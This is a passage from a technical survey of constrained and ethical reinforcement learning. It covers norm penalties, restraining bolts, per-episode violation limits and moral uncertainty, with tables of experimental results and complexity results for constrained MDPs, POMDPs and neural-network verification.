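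With neural networks, a weight that is too large makes the agents worse at their task, so a designer who is unsure cannot simply choose a larger one, as they could in the exact theory. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues found that weights of 5 or more reduced the agents' own returns and barely improved their ethical returns. A weight that is too small permits selfish behaviour, so the designer has to find a suitable range by experiment. In their study, this took seven training runs per game, each with tens of millions of steps.

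### Restraining bolts for neural networks

The restraining bolts of Neufeld and colleagues use automata to detect norm violations and subtract a penalty for each one. Computing the penalties exactly took up to 256 GB of memory for two norms in a small environment. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) adapts the method to deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action with a neural network instead of a table. The paper also uses the method with PPO.

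The learning algorithms stay the same. The network receives a description of the game and one extra input for each state of each automaton, which is 1 if the automaton is in that state and 0 otherwise. Three norms with three-state automata would multiply the size of a table by 27, but they add only nine inputs to a network.

To find the penalties, the researchers tried 100 combinations for each set of norms, with values between 50 and 5,000. They trained five policies for each combination and ranked the results by

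$$\frac{\text{average score}}{\text{highest possible score}}+\sum_i 10^{p_i} f_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the share of possible violations of norm $i$ that the agent avoids and $p_i$ is the norm's priority level. A norm one level higher counts ten times as much. The search is expensive: for the hardest norms, training one policy takes about five hours on one processor core, so 500 policies take about 2,500 core-hours.

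This ranking deliberately weakens the finite theory's strict order of norms, which would keep a self-driving car in the garage forever to avoid any risk of a collision. Under the weaker ranking, a large improvement on a lower norm can justify slightly more violations of a higher one.

The tests used a small Pac-Man maze with two ghosts. One norm forbids eating ghosts. Another requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points, and it takes priority when the two conflict. Each row of the table averages results from 20 policies over 10,000 games each.

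| Norms | Algorithm | Ghosts eaten per game | Games without the required ghost | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | PPO | 3.64 | 73% | 85% |
| Eat no ghosts | PPO | 0.005 | – | 89% |
| Eat a ghost early | PPO | – | 5.6% | 83% |
| Both | PPO | 1.03 | 3.6% | 82% |
| Both | Deep Q-learning | 0.09 | 41% | 18% |

With both norms, the best behaviour is to eat exactly one ghost, and PPO came close to this. Deep Q-learning mostly obeyed the less important norm and lost most of its games. PPO also learned a norm that applies only after a violation. This norm requires Pac-Man to stop for one turn after eating a ghost, and PPO almost never broke it.

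The agents could also learn simpler norms from images of the game. They ate only 0.0009 ghosts per game when eating ghosts was forbidden. But training from images failed when the two norms conflicted, because the penalty for not eating a ghost comes long after the missed opportunity.

One part of the finite guarantee holds for any number of states. If the automata receive correct information about what happened, the penalties count exactly the violations that the formulas describe. But no theorem ensures that the chosen penalties make compliance optimal or that the network learns the optimal policy. A rate of 0.0048 forbidden ghosts per game amounts to about 960 over the 200,000 test games.

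The automata get their information from labels such as "ate a blue ghost", which the game supplies. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that relying on such labels is a strong assumption outside games, and that wrong labels cause undeserved or missing penalties. The labels also matter after training, because the network takes the automaton states as inputs. If a merchant has to reach the market before sunset but cannot see whether the sun has set, the automaton's state is hidden too, and the merchant needs a belief about it.

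### Laws about causes and intentions

Automata can handle norms about sequences of events, but some laws depend on more than the sequence of events. Ashton (2020), in *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques*, classifies laws by what an agent needs to know to obey them. A speed limit depends only on the present state, but many other laws depend on past states and actions, so a law-abiding policy needs memory even if the agent observes the full current state.

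Other laws prohibit causing an outcome, not the outcome itself. The UK's financial regulator forbids trading algorithms from creating or contributing to disorderly markets, but markets can also become disorderly on their own. To tell whether it contributed to the disorder, the agent needs a causal model that predicts what would have happened if it had acted otherwise, because even a complete record of events cannot show this by itself.

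Constraints on intent are harder still to encode. US law prohibits placing an order with the intention of cancelling it. Suppose two traders place the same order and cancel it after the same news. One changed plans because of the news, and the other would have cancelled anyway. Their records are identical, so no automaton that reads the record can penalise only the second trader. The traders' policies differ in what each would have done without the news. The law therefore also falls outside the framework of constrained MDPs, where the cost of an action depends on the state and the action but not on the rest of the policy.

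Ashton notes that courts use several levels of intent, some of which require only that the outcome was foreseeable. An agent with a good predictive model could check before acting whether an outcome is foreseeable.

### Limits for every episode

A norm can also depend on history more simply, by limiting the number of violations per episode. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, compared four training methods in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and fights monsters. They trained a network with memory in 183 runs of a billion steps each.

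They defined three dilemmas. In the first, the agent may not kill harmless creatures, although these are an easy source of food. In the second, it may not harvest more than eight units of wood per episode. In the third, it may not kill hostile creatures that are more than five tiles away. The third turned out not to be a real dilemma, because even an agent without ethical training almost never killed hostile creatures from that distance.

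One method subtracts a fixed penalty for each violation and, in some versions, ends the episode after too many. Another gives the ethical reward a fixed weight and tries several weights. A third uses a Lagrange multiplier to limit the average number of violations. The fourth scores each episode as a whole:

$$u=\sigma\big(12\,(k+\tfrac12-v)\big)\,R-v.$$

Here $R$ is the game score, $v$ the number of violations, $k$ the number allowed, and $\sigma$ a function that rises steeply from 0 to 1 as its argument goes from negative to positive. With $k=1$ and a game score of 34, an episode is worth 34 without violations, 32.9 with one and −1.9 with two. A good episode cannot make up for a bad one, because the formula applies to each episode before any averaging.

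To train with this formula, the agent receives the change in $u$ at each step as its reward, so the rewards add up to the final value of $u$. The agent also has to see its score and violations so far, because the penalty for a second kill is far larger than for the first.

The four methods had nearly the same average return and average violations. The theory of expected costs predicts this, since both averages are linear in the occupancy measure and the weighted methods can already reach the best combinations. The methods differed in their worst episodes. The table compares three agents with similar returns in the dilemma about harmless creatures.

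| Method | Average return | Episodes with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode formula, one kill allowed | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed weight | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The gap between the first two methods is small here. It was much larger in the wood dilemma, where the worst tenth of episodes averaged 1.14 violations with the per-episode formula and 3.73 with the Lagrange multiplier. That result is less certain, however, because one of the training runs collapsed and there were only three runs per setting.

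When Singh and colleagues gave the extra information about past violations to an agent with a fixed weight, its worst episodes hardly improved, so this information does not explain the difference.

No single episode is guaranteed to be free of violations. The agent allowed one kill used it in about half of its episodes. A kill was worth about 2.5 points in the game and the formula subtracted only 1, so using the allowance made sense. With no kills allowed, violations almost disappeared, and the average return fell to 30.9, compared with 37.1 for an agent without ethical training. A fixed penalty did nearly as well, with a kill in about 1% of episodes and a return of 31.8.

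Even perfect training would not make the allowance a hard limit. A second kill lowers the value of a typical episode by about 35 points, so a 1% risk of one lowers the expected value by about 0.35. The optimal policy takes that risk whenever doing so gains more than that. The training is also slightly inaccurate, because the changes in $u$ add up exactly only without discounting. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.99, the error was up to 3 or 4 points of return.

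### When the agent does not know what is ethical

All these methods assume that someone has already specified what counts as a violation. *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) treats that specification as another hidden part of the state. Its agent is in a POMDP where the true ethical utility function is one of several candidates, and the agent can learn which one by asking or observing people.

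Their simplest example is a deliberately absurd problem called Cake or Death. The agent believes there is a 50% chance that baking cakes is ethical and a 50% chance that killing people is. Baking a cake is worth 1 if baking is ethical, killing three people is worth 3 if killing is ethical, and the wrong choice is worth 0. Without asking, the agent can expect a value of 0.5 from baking or 1.5 from killing. Asking a companion which is ethical and then doing it has an expected value of $(1+3)/2=2$, so the agent asks.

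In an earlier design, the agent's objective changed as it learned, so the agent could have a reason to avoid information that would change its objective. In the POMDP formulation, the objective stays the same and only the agent's belief about it changes, so the agent gains nothing by avoiding information.

But the agent's behavior in this example depends heavily on the numbers. If the penalty for asking were greater than 0.5, the agent would kill three people without asking. It would do the same if the companion were right only 70% of the time. Even after the answer "baking is ethical", killing would have an expected value of $0.3\times3=0.9$, compared with 0.7 for baking. The agent would gain nothing by asking because no answer could change its choice.

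Abel and colleagues argue that an agent of this kind would not perform horrible medical experiments to find out whether such experiments are wrong, because the penalty for exploring this way would be too high. That is true only if the candidate utility functions penalize the experiments. In Cake or Death, killing people when it is wrong carries no penalty. If the penalty were 100, the agent would kill only if it were more than 97% sure that killing was right. The true utility function must also be among the candidates, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero.

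Like the sign in the corridor, the companion's answer is lost to an agent that remembers only a finite window of readings.

In some moral disagreements, there may be no hidden fact for a companion to reveal. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) trains agents that divide their credence among several ethical theories. In simple environments, this uncertainty helped to prevent the extreme behaviour that can follow from commitment to a single theory. But weighing theories against each other requires a common scale, and the choice of scale can change the agent's decision. In Cake or Death, if a cake were worth 10 instead of 1 under the theory that favours baking, the agent would bake at once rather than kill, although each theory would still recommend the same action.

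Ranking the theories avoids some of these comparisons. The planning model in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) allows several moral theories, some of which may share a rank. It assumes a finite set of states and a fixed number of steps.

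## What makes the computation hard, and which assumptions make it feasible

Many of the assumptions in these theorems, such as a finite set of states or a fixed number of steps, keep the computation manageable. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of its input size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also yield one for thousands of other problems, such as packing a knapsack optimally. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any of these problems, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

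Finding the best policy under an expected-cost limit in a finite, fully observable environment takes polynomial time, because the problem is a linear programme. The problem becomes much harder when the environment has many continuous dimensions or a hidden state, or when every run must respect the limit. Checking a neural network exactly is also hard.

### Many dimensions

With 10 cells per axis, a grid has a million cells in six dimensions and a trillion in twelve. *Lower Bound On the Computational Complexity of Discounted Markov Decision Problems* proves that finding a near-optimal policy for $S$ states and $A$ actions takes at least on the order of $S^2A$ steps, the size of the full table of transition probabilities, even for a randomised algorithm. With ten actions, this comes to $10^{13}$ steps in six dimensions, or about three hours at a billion steps per second, and $10^{25}$ steps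 in twelve dimensions, or about 300 million years.

A robot can reach only a few nearby cells in one step, so most entries in this table are zero and a program can skip them. The lower bound also falls to the order of $SA/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, if the probabilities are stored in certain forms. But the number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

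One might hope to avoid the grid with a cleverer choice of points. Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989), in *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming*, limit how much this can help. In their model, the state has $n$ coordinates and the action has $m$, all between 0 and 1. An algorithm may ask for the cost of any action in any state and for the probability density of any transition. Both functions are Lipschitz continuous, which means that their slopes have a fixed upper bound. To compute the optimal value of every state to within $\varepsilon$, the algorithm needs in the worst case at least on the order of

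$$\left(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\varepsilon}\right)^{2n+m}$$

queries. The exponent is $2n+m$ because a transition involves a state, a next state and an action.

The proof divides the space of transitions into small cells of width $w$ and considers an adversary who can change the problem in any cell the algorithm has not checked. If the algorithm has checked too few cells, the adversary can make low-cost next states slightly more likely in some unchecked cells and high-cost ones slightly less likely in others. The limit on slopes allows changes of order $w$. The algorithm still receives the same answers, so it must give the same output even though the true values have changed.

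Small changes in transition probabilities matter because they act at every step. With $\gamma=0.99$, an agent that incurs a cost of 1 at every step forever has a total discounted cost of 100. An undetected 0.01% chance per step of moving permanently to a region with no cost lowers the expected total by about 1.

For an arm with six joint angles, six joint speeds and six motors, the exponent is 30, so halving the error multiplies the bound by about a billion. The bound also applies to constrained problems, because an unconstrained problem is a constrained one whose limit is too loose to have any effect. If some region can be reached in one step from every state, whatever action the agent takes, $(1-\gamma)^2$ improves to $1-\gamma$, but the exponent stays the same.

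The 1989 paper also stated the bounds for finding a near-optimal policy, which an agent needs more than it needs exact values. In *Errata: "The Complexity of Dynamic Programming"*, Chow and Tsitsiklis (2007) concede that their short argument does not prove the bounds for policies, but they still think the claim is most likely true.

The adversary argument requires knowing in advance which points the algorithm will sample, so it doesn't apply when the points are chosen at random. The average of $N$ random samples has a typical error proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, whatever the dimension. Rust uses this in *Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality* to avoid exponential growth for problems with finitely many actions. But the computation required also depends on how steep the transition probabilities are, and steepness can grow exponentially with dimension. For example, the density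 $2x$ for one coordinate has a slope of 2, while the joint density of twelve independent coordinates of this kind has slopes of up to $2^{12}=4{,}096$.

### Hidden states

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proves that finding the best policy in a POMDP over a finite number of steps is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and includes all of NP and probably much harder problems.

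A logical game shows why it is hard to decide whether an agent in a POMDP can be certain of success. The agent and a coin take turns setting the variables of a formula to true or false, and the agent wants to be certain that every condition in the formula is met. Deciding whether it can is PSPACE-complete. The game becomes a POMDP if the environment secretly picks one condition at the start and checks only that one. The hidden state then has to record only the chosen condition, whether it has been met and which variable is set next, so 50 conditions and 20 variables need about 2,000 states. Since the agent doesn't know which condition was chosen, it can be certain of success only if it can satisfy them all.

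If we treat a failed condition as an accident, the same argument shows that deciding whether any policy avoids accidents with certainty is already PSPACE-hard. The exponential number of belief supports therefore reflects the difficulty of the problem itself, not just of one way of computing shields.

Accepting an approximate solution or considering only policies with a short description makes the problem only a little easier. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows for several versions of the problem that polynomial-time algorithms are unlikely to guarantee a result within a constant factor or a constant amount of the optimum, and in some cases provably cannot. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, finding the best policy with a short description is complete for $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$, a class that contains NP and lies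 within PSPACE.

Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can decide, for every infinite-horizon POMDP (one with no limit on the number of steps), whether some policy has a value above a given threshold. Roughly, the probabilities in a belief can have any number of digits, so they can encode the memory of any computer program. Deciding whether the value passes the threshold can then be as hard as deciding whether the program ever stops, which Turing proved impossible in general.

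Discounting makes approximate answers possible. With $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards of at most 1, everything after step 66 adds less than 0.01 to the total, so a planner can ignore it. But with five possible readings per step, the planner still has about $10^{46}$ sequences to plan for over those 66 steps. If the requirement is to stay safe forever, there is no step after which the planner can ignore what happens.

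Learning poses a separate difficulty. Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved in 2016, as Zaccaria and colleagues note, that learning a near-optimal policy in an unknown POMDP can take exponentially many samples. Suppose, for example, that a door opens only after the right sequence of ten moves, with four options for each, and the agent sees nothing until the end. There are about a million sequences, and a failed attempt rules out only one. If the agent could see after each move whether it was still on the right track, it would need at most 40 attempts. A danger can be just as hard to discover if only one of the million sequences damages the robot.

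### Limits that every run must respect

Suppose a robot has 10 units of charge and a choice of three deliveries. One uses 6 units and earns 10 points. The other two use 5 units each and earn 8 points each. With 10 units, the robot does best by making both 5-unit deliveries, for 16 points. If only average use had to stay within 10 units, the robot could always make the 6-unit delivery and add a 5-unit one with probability 0.8. This would earn 16.4 points on average, but four runs in five would need 11 units.

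A linear programme finds the second plan easily because it can use fractions of deliveries. Finding the first plan is a knapsack problem. McMahan and Zhu (2024) use this connection in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* to prove that finding the best policy is NP-complete when the total cost must stay within the budget at all times. The proof needs only one state and two actions, such as making or skipping the delivery on offer at each step. Randomness doesn't help because every possible outcome has to fit the budget, so the agent can do at least as well by always picking the best one.

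A limit on expected cost leads to the same problem if the policy must be deterministic. The plan then either includes a delivery or leaves it out, so the expected charge used equals the actual charge used. Designers may still want a deterministic policy because it makes the same decision every time.

With two limits, even finding a policy that satisfies both can be NP-hard. Suppose a robot has to send every parcel up in one of two lifts, and each lift can carry half of the total weight. A permitted policy exists only if the parcels split into two equally heavy groups, and deciding whether they do is NP-complete. McMahan and Zhu point out that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can then guarantee a permitted policy with any useful fraction of the best reward.

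These problems are hard only if the costs have many digits. If charge comes in whole units and the budget is 10, there are only eleven possible totals, and a small table of the best reward for each total solves the delivery problem. McMahan and Zhu generalise this method by adding the cost so far to the state, keeping only totals the agent can reach through actions certain to stay within the budget. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of digits in the costs grows at most logarithmically with the size of the problem. A battery gauge that shows whole percentages meets this condition.

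*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives an algorithm that finds deterministic policies as close to optimal as desired when there is a single limit. The limit can apply to the expected cost or to the total cost of every run, or it can be one that must hold at all times.

### Checking a neural network

Many neural networks consist of units that compute $\max(0,x)$, so each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying simple properties of such a network exactly is NP-complete. If we know which units output zero, the network is a linear function and a linear programme can check the property. But 300 units have up to $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, possible combinations of units that output zero and units that pass their input on.

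The units can also express logic. If $x$, $y$ and $z$ are each 0 or 1, then $1-\max(0,\,1-x-y-z)$ is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and otherwise 0. A network can therefore count how many conditions of a logical formula an input satisfies. Asking whether its output can reach the total number of conditions is the same as asking whether the formula has a solution, which is NP-complete. (The full proof also has to force the inputs to be 0 or 1.)

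A controller uses its network at every step, so a policy with 300 units involves 15,000 on-or-off choices over 50 steps. The safety question becomes undecidable over unlimited time, even without randomness or hidden state. The update $x_{t+1}=\max(0,Ax_t)$ can simulate any computer program if the matrix $A$ is large enough, so no algorithm can decide for every matrix and starting point whether the state ever reaches zero.

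To avoid computing exact answers, practical verifiers enclose a network's outputs in boxes and stop after a fixed number of steps. The learned backup policy of Yun and colleagues doesn't require analysing the whole network, because its safety layer simulates only a single path from the current state.

### Allowing a small excess

*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for many kinds of constraints by allowing small violations. For any $\varepsilon>0$, the algorithm returns a policy that achieves at least as much reward as the best policy satisfying the constraints and exceeds each limit by at most $\varepsilon$. If it returns no policy, it correctly reports that none satisfies the constraints. The environment must be finite, fully observable and known, and the costs must not be too large.

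Like a probabilistic shield with a risk budget, the algorithm adds a budget $b$ to the state, and the agent chooses a budget $b_{s'}$ for every possible next state along with its action $a$. For a limit on expected cost, these choices must satisfy

$$c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,b_{s'}\le b.$$

This turns a limit on the whole run into a check at each step. But with 20 possible next states and ten possible budgets for each, there are still $10^{20}$ ways to assign the budgets.

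McMahan's algorithm goes through the next states one at a time and keeps only the running total of the sum, rounded up to a multiple of a small unit. If there are 1,000 possible totals, it needs about 20 × 10 × 1,000 = 200,000 operations instead of $10^{20}$. The rounding errors add up over next states and over time, but with $S$ states and $H$ steps, a unit of $\varepsilon/(1+(S+1)H)$ keeps their total below $\varepsilon$. The algorithm also loosens each check by the largest possible rounding error, so it never rejects a policy that meets the real limits, and the policy it returns therefore loses no reward.

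| Limit | What the returned policy satisfies | Covered for continuous states |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost at most $B$ | Expected total cost at most $B+\varepsilon$ | Yes |
| Total cost at most $B$ in every run | Total cost at most $B+\varepsilon$ in every run | Yes |
| Total cost above $B$ with probability at most $p$ | Total cost above $B+\varepsilon$ with probability at most $p+\varepsilon$ | No |

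The algorithm can handle a fixed number of such limits at once. A summary of *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a vehicle that must never run out of fuel, must keep its expected CO2 emissions low, and must have only a small probability of heavy wear.

How much the excess matters depends on the limit. If costs count collisions in whole numbers and no run may contain any, then $\varepsilon=0.5$ gives an exact guarantee, because a total of at most 0.5 can only be zero. But if the permitted probability of an accident is 0.001, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 allows a probability of 0.011, eleven times the limit. For limits on probability, the running time grows as $1/\varepsilon^9$, so each halving of $\varepsilon$ multiplies it by 512. It grows this fast because the algorithm has to add the rounded cost so far to the state.

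An operator could also subtract $\varepsilon$ from the limit in advance, but this may reduce the reward a lot. If a robot has 10 units of charge and its only delivery uses exactly 10, a limit of 9.9 rules out the delivery. McMahan and Zhu prove that when a limit must hold at all times, an arbitrarily small change in it can make the best achievable reward jump in this way.

A polynomial-time algorithm can also be slow. With one limit and costs between 0 and 1, the bound on the running time is of order $H^7S^6A/\varepsilon^3$. For a grid with 49 cells, four actions, ten steps and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is about $5\times10^{20}$ operations. Adding a second limit multiplies the bound by $6\times10^{15}$. Some dependence on the number of limits is unavoidable, because McMahan proves that the problem becomes NP-hard again when that number grows with the size of the environment.

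This affects the abstract's claim about limits on expected cost that must hold at every time. The paper models them as a separate limit for each time step, so a run of 100 steps has 100 limits, and the stated running time is no longer polynomial in the length of the run.

### The continuous version

For continuous states, McMahan divides the space into cells and runs the same algorithm, but the policy may then also lose up to $\varepsilon$ in reward. The theorem covers only one-dimensional states that lie in an interval, such as positions along a corridor, and it requires rewards, costs and transition probabilities to be Lipschitz continuous in the state. For a corridor 1 metre long, with Lipschitz constants that sum to 10 and the other numbers unchanged, the method needs about 2,000 cells, and the bound on the running time is about $10^{30}$ operations.

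The assumptions fit some tasks badly. A cost of 1 for touching a wall and 0 otherwise is discontinuous at the wall. A smooth cost that rises as the robot approaches the wall is allowed, but exceeding the cost limit by $\varepsilon$ may then mean that the robot touches the wall.

Precise motion also raises the bound on running time. If the robot's next position follows a bell curve, making the curve ten times narrower makes the density up to 100 times steeper. The number of cells grows in proportion to this slope, and the running time grows with the sixth power of the number of cells, so the bound can grow by a factor of $10^{12}$. If motion is perfectly predictable, the density does not exist and the bound does not apply.

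The guarantee for limits on every run is also weakened by its error bound, which is proportional to the cell width divided by the smallest non-zero probability of moving to a cell. Suppose the next position can be anywhere within a range of 1 metre. With 1 cm cells, at least one of the 100 cells has a probability of 1% or less, and with 1 mm cells, at least one has a probability of 0.1% or less. The ratio never falls below 1 metre, so smaller cells do not bring the error bound to zero. The theorem therefore seems to guarantee little about such limits when motion is spread over a continuous range.

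### Short horizons and informative sensors

Hidden states are easier to handle over short runs. In 2019, Khonji, Jasour and Williams showed how to approximate the best policy for a constrained POMDP in polynomial time when the number of steps is fixed. According to McMahan, their method covers limits on expected cost and on the probability of exceeding a budget.

With four actions and five readings, a history can continue in 20 ways at each step. This gives 3.2 million histories after five steps, about $10^{13}$ after ten and about $10^{26}$ after twenty. For any fixed number of steps, the number of histories is polynomial in the number of actions and readings, but the exponent is the number of steps. A robot on a long mission could plan a few steps at a time, but limiting each short plan is not equivalent to imposing the intended limit on the whole mission.

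Informative sensors can help on longer runs. Let $Ob$ be the distribution of readings under the belief $b$. The sensors are informative if there is some $\alpha>0$ such that, for any two beliefs,

$$\|Ob-Ob'\|_1\ge\alpha\,\|b-b'\|_1,$$

where the double bars mean the sum of absolute differences. For the camera that watches the door, $\alpha$ is 0.4, the difference between its chances of reading "open" for an open door and for a closed one. If the readings are the same either way, $\alpha$ is zero and the condition fails.

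Liu, Chung and colleagues proved in 2022 that under a condition of this kind, the number of samples needed to learn grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and with $1/\alpha$. The condition excludes combination locks, where the readings carry no information until the end. Their algorithm may still need an impractical amount of computation. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi showed in the same year that planning with informative sensors takes quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential. Informative readings soon correct a wrong belief, so a short window of recent readings is enough for planning.

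Both results concern reward without cost limits, and the condition is demanding. The 7×7 grid of Zaccaria and colleagues has 49 cells but only five possible readings, so different beliefs about the robot's position must sometimes produce the same distribution of readings. Weaker versions of the condition allow several readings in a row. Three readings have 125 possible combinations, which could in principle be enough, but the number of samples needed also grows with the number of possible moves between readings.

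### From the worst case to a particular task

A hardness theorem states that no fast algorithm works on every problem of a certain type. A warehouse robot faces only one such problem, which may be easier than the ones constructed to prove the theorem. McMahan tested three methods on knapsack problems, which are NP-hard, and all three achieved high value. The fastest, which used function approximation and has no guarantee, exceeded the budget the most. The new algorithm almost always stayed within the budget. A textbook approximation method always did, but it was the slowest.

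When an algorithm has no guarantee, an operator can still check the policy it produces, which is often much easier than finding one. If discounted costs lie between 0 and 10, about 15,000 independent runs are enough to bound a policy's expected cost to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. These must be new runs, not used in training. The number needed does not depend on the dimension of the problem or the kind of memory the agent has. This is consistent with exact policy evaluation being hard, because that many runs cannot distinguish an expected cost of 1 from one of 1.000001. The runs also provide little information about rare accidents.

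Checking how much reward a policy gives up is harder, because the best possible return is unknown. An easier version of the problem, in which the agent sees the state, can provide an upper bound. That agent can always ignore the extra information, so its best return within the limit is at least as high as that of an agent that can't see the state. In the grid of Zaccaria and colleagues, the planner that could not see its position earned 82% of this bound, so its policy achieves at least 82% of the optimum. Proving this requires only the linear programme for the visible grid.

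The operator also has to check the assumptions behind a guarantee. If the model is known, some checks are simple calculations, such as computing $\alpha$ from the table of sensor probabilities. Zaccaria and colleagues mention a test for filter stability that compares how strongly the transitions mix the states with how much the readings reveal. This test is sufficient but not necessary, and very informative sensors can fail it even though they make the problem easier. If the model comes from data, the operator has to rely on knowledge of how the system works, because a few thousand safe runs would probably miss a single dangerous sequence out of a million.
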